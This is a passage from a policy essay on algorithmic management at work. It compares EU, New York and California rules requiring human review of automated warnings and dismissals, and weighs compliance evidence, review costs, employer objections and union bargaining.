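Workplace bargaining could also contribute. German works councils, the elected bodies that represent a firm's employees, have a legal say over technology that monitors behavior or performance. Part of the gap may also be due to underreporting by European managers, who have a reason not to disclose practices that might be illegal. The gap looked much narrower when workers were asked. Pay explains little of the gap, since warehouse and delivery work is low-paid on both sides of the Atlantic.

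Comparing places before and after a law changes would be more convincing than comparing continents. Researchers could follow warehouses in California and neighboring states through July 2027, or platforms in the four EU countries that met the deadline and in those that missed it. They would need to measure how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they reverse a decision and how long suspended workers wait. Asking managers whether a person reviews decisions would be much less useful, because managers have a new reason to say yes once the law requires it.

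### One European law, different working conditions

Article 22 of the GDPR is the same in Poland as in France, so differences within the EU must come from something else. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) uses the AIM-WORK survey to compare member states. Some combinations of digital monitoring and algorithmic management were associated with less autonomy and more intense work, and workers in manual, routine jobs were more affected than those in intellectual ones. These associations appeared almost only in Central and Eastern Europe. In Western countries, job quality was generally neither better nor worse under these systems.

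Mariscal De Gante Martin and colleagues argue that labor-market institutions, such as collective bargaining, prevented the harm in the West. That is plausible, because employers using the same software can negotiate targets with workers in one country and impose them in another. But Eastern and Western countries also differ in wages, industries and the kinds of jobs multinational companies place there. A Slovak car plant and a Dutch bank might use equally strict software with very different effects, even if their workers had the same bargaining power. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the institutions unless it accounts for these differences.

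The study also measures working conditions, which can be poor even where every warning gets a careful review. But it is evidence against the idea that a formal right is enough, because workers in the East had that right too.

Three of the four countries that met the platform work directive's deadline (Estonia, Lithuania and Slovakia) are in the region where the study found worse conditions. Any effect of the directive may therefore appear there first, although the study covered regular jobs and the directive covers only platform work.

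### New York's missing audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use covered hiring software to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify applicants. The law doesn't require human review, but it is one of the few rules on automated decisions about work for which researchers have measured compliance.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents at 391 employers, as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces or overrules human judgment, or counts for more than any other factor. An employer that decides its recruiters have the final say can conclude that it doesn't need an audit, and outsiders can't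 distinguish this from a violation.

Enforcement was also weak. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found that city officials had checked 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. The state's auditors checked the same companies and identified at least 17 possible cases.

SB 947 could run into the same difficulty, since its duties also depend on how much the employer relied on the software. Its advantages over New York's law are that the employer carries the burden of proof and that a dismissed employee has a stronger reason to complain than an applicant who never learned why they weren't called.

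### When required review becomes nominal

Critics of human-review rules object that a company can comply by having someone sign off on decisions without really reviewing them. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, although many states already required a doctor's review.

In the warehouse example, a proper ten-minute review costs $5 and a ten-second approval costs 8 cents. Suppose each unreviewed warning carries a $500 penalty if the state finds out. Skipping review saves $5, so it pays only if the chance of a penalty is below 1%. But the ten-second approval saves $4.92 and leaves a signature and a matching scanner log to show an inspector. The penalty therefore discourages the company from skipping review but gives it little reason to do more than a nominal one.

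One response is to regulate reviewers' working conditions. The directive's requirements on staffing, authority and protection from punishment address two causes of failed oversight, too little time and too little power. An inspector could detect too little time from ordinary records, since a reviewer who approved 1,000 warnings in under three hours can't have examined them. The directive does less to ensure that reviewers have the information they need. It entitles workers to discuss the facts after a decision but doesn't clearly require the decision-maker to ask them beforehand, which for the picker is the most important step in the process.

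It also matters who reviews the case. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) calls for an enforceable right to *independent* human review. That would help call-center workers whose own supervisor uses accurate statistics to get rid of them. According to the union federation industriAll Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation wants workers to have the right to challenge and overturn automated decisions. The power to overturn matters because a person can admit an error without correcting it. Air Canada's representative admitted the chatbot's mistake and still didn't pay.

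Making companies liable for wrong decisions, rather than only for missing reviews, changes the calculation more directly. In the earlier example, a $6 review paid for itself once an error cost the company more than $300. Suppose a wrongly suspended courier loses $600 in income and the law makes the platform pay it back. Review then pays if more than half of such couriers claim the money. If only a tenth do, an error costs the platform $60 on average, and the platform saves money by skipping review. The incentive to review therefore depends on workers knowing what happened and being able to claim easily, which makes the notices in SB 947 and the directive more important than they look.

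Aloisi and De Stefano would also keep employers responsible when an outside vendor supplies the software. Otherwise, the employer could blame the vendor for a wrong score, and the vendor could respond that it didn't dismiss anyone.

### The employers' case

BusinessEurope (2026), which represents European employers' associations, argues that the EU needs no new law on algorithmic management. It lists ten laws that already apply, calls the Platform Work Directive "over-prescriptive" and warns that more duties would delay the use of AI and widen Europe's productivity gap with other regions. It would prefer a single guide to the existing rules and lower compliance costs for small companies. Bitkom (2026), the German digital-industry association, adds that a new law would duplicate rules on transparency and human oversight in the GDPR, the AI Act and the directive.

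The complaint about duplication is fair for a delivery platform that uses AI, because all three laws could apply to the same suspension. It is much less convincing for an ordinary warehouse with a spreadsheet rule, because neither the AI Act nor the directive covers it. Article 22 might apply there, but Aloisi and De Stefano note that a system can comply with data-protection law and still set unreasonable targets.

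The cost of review depends on which decisions the law covers. Examining all 1,000 weekly warnings in the warehouse example costs $5,000 a week, a real expense for a company with thin margins. At the same $30 an hour, spending an hour on each of the six or so weekly dismissals in Baltimore would have cost about $180 a week. A law that requires careful review of dismissals, suspensions and final warnings, and allows sample checks of the rest, would cost far less than one that requires the same review for every automated message. But it would have to let reviewers reopen earlier warnings, or dismissals would be based on old mistakes.

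Employers can also argue that software is more consistent than people. If one supervisor cancels one in five warnings and another cancels one in fifty, a picker's record depends partly on who was on shift. The hiring experiments support this concern, since professionals working without AI had their own preferences, and those working with it often rejected its good advice. But consistency is an advantage only if the rule is sound. Software that ignores broken equipment will make the same mistake about every picker in the heavy-goods aisle.

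A company can reduce the differences between reviewers by giving them shared criteria and rechecking a sample of their decisions. Asking for written reasons could also help, as long as reviewers have to explain a confirmed warning as fully as a cancelled one.

### Bargaining over the target

Reviewing warnings one at a time is an expensive way to deal with a bad target. If the company excluded the hours when a lift is out of service from the target, it would eliminate every unfair warning from the heavy-goods aisle without any review. Workers know which equipment breaks down, so they may be able to suggest such changes before the software is switched on.

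In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Anna Milanez of the OECD tested this kind of consultation in three German manufacturing firms. Workers took part in a laboratory experiment with a simulated management system, and the researchers changed its settings to affect productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works-council representatives then discussed the design and agreed on a version they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

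Aloisi and De Stefano overstate the experiment's result when they cite it as a finding that consultation preserved productivity gains. The result concerns what the participants expected of a simulation. Nobody measured output after months of real use, when a manager under pressure might tighten the settings again. The experiment does show that managers and workers sometimes want compatible things from the software, at least in firms where they are used to negotiating.

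Consultation also leaves the final choice to the employer. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before installing it gives them no real influence, and that unions should be able to bargain over whether and how a company introduces it.

SB 947 doesn't apply to workers whose union contract explicitly waives it, sets their pay and conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". A union could use this exemption to negotiate something better than corroboration, such as a target that excludes equipment failures or a reviewer from outside the supervisor's department. But the law doesn't define how much protection is enough, so a weak union might trade its members' rights for a vague clause. Pickers without a union are still covered by the law, but they have nobody to negotiate their target.
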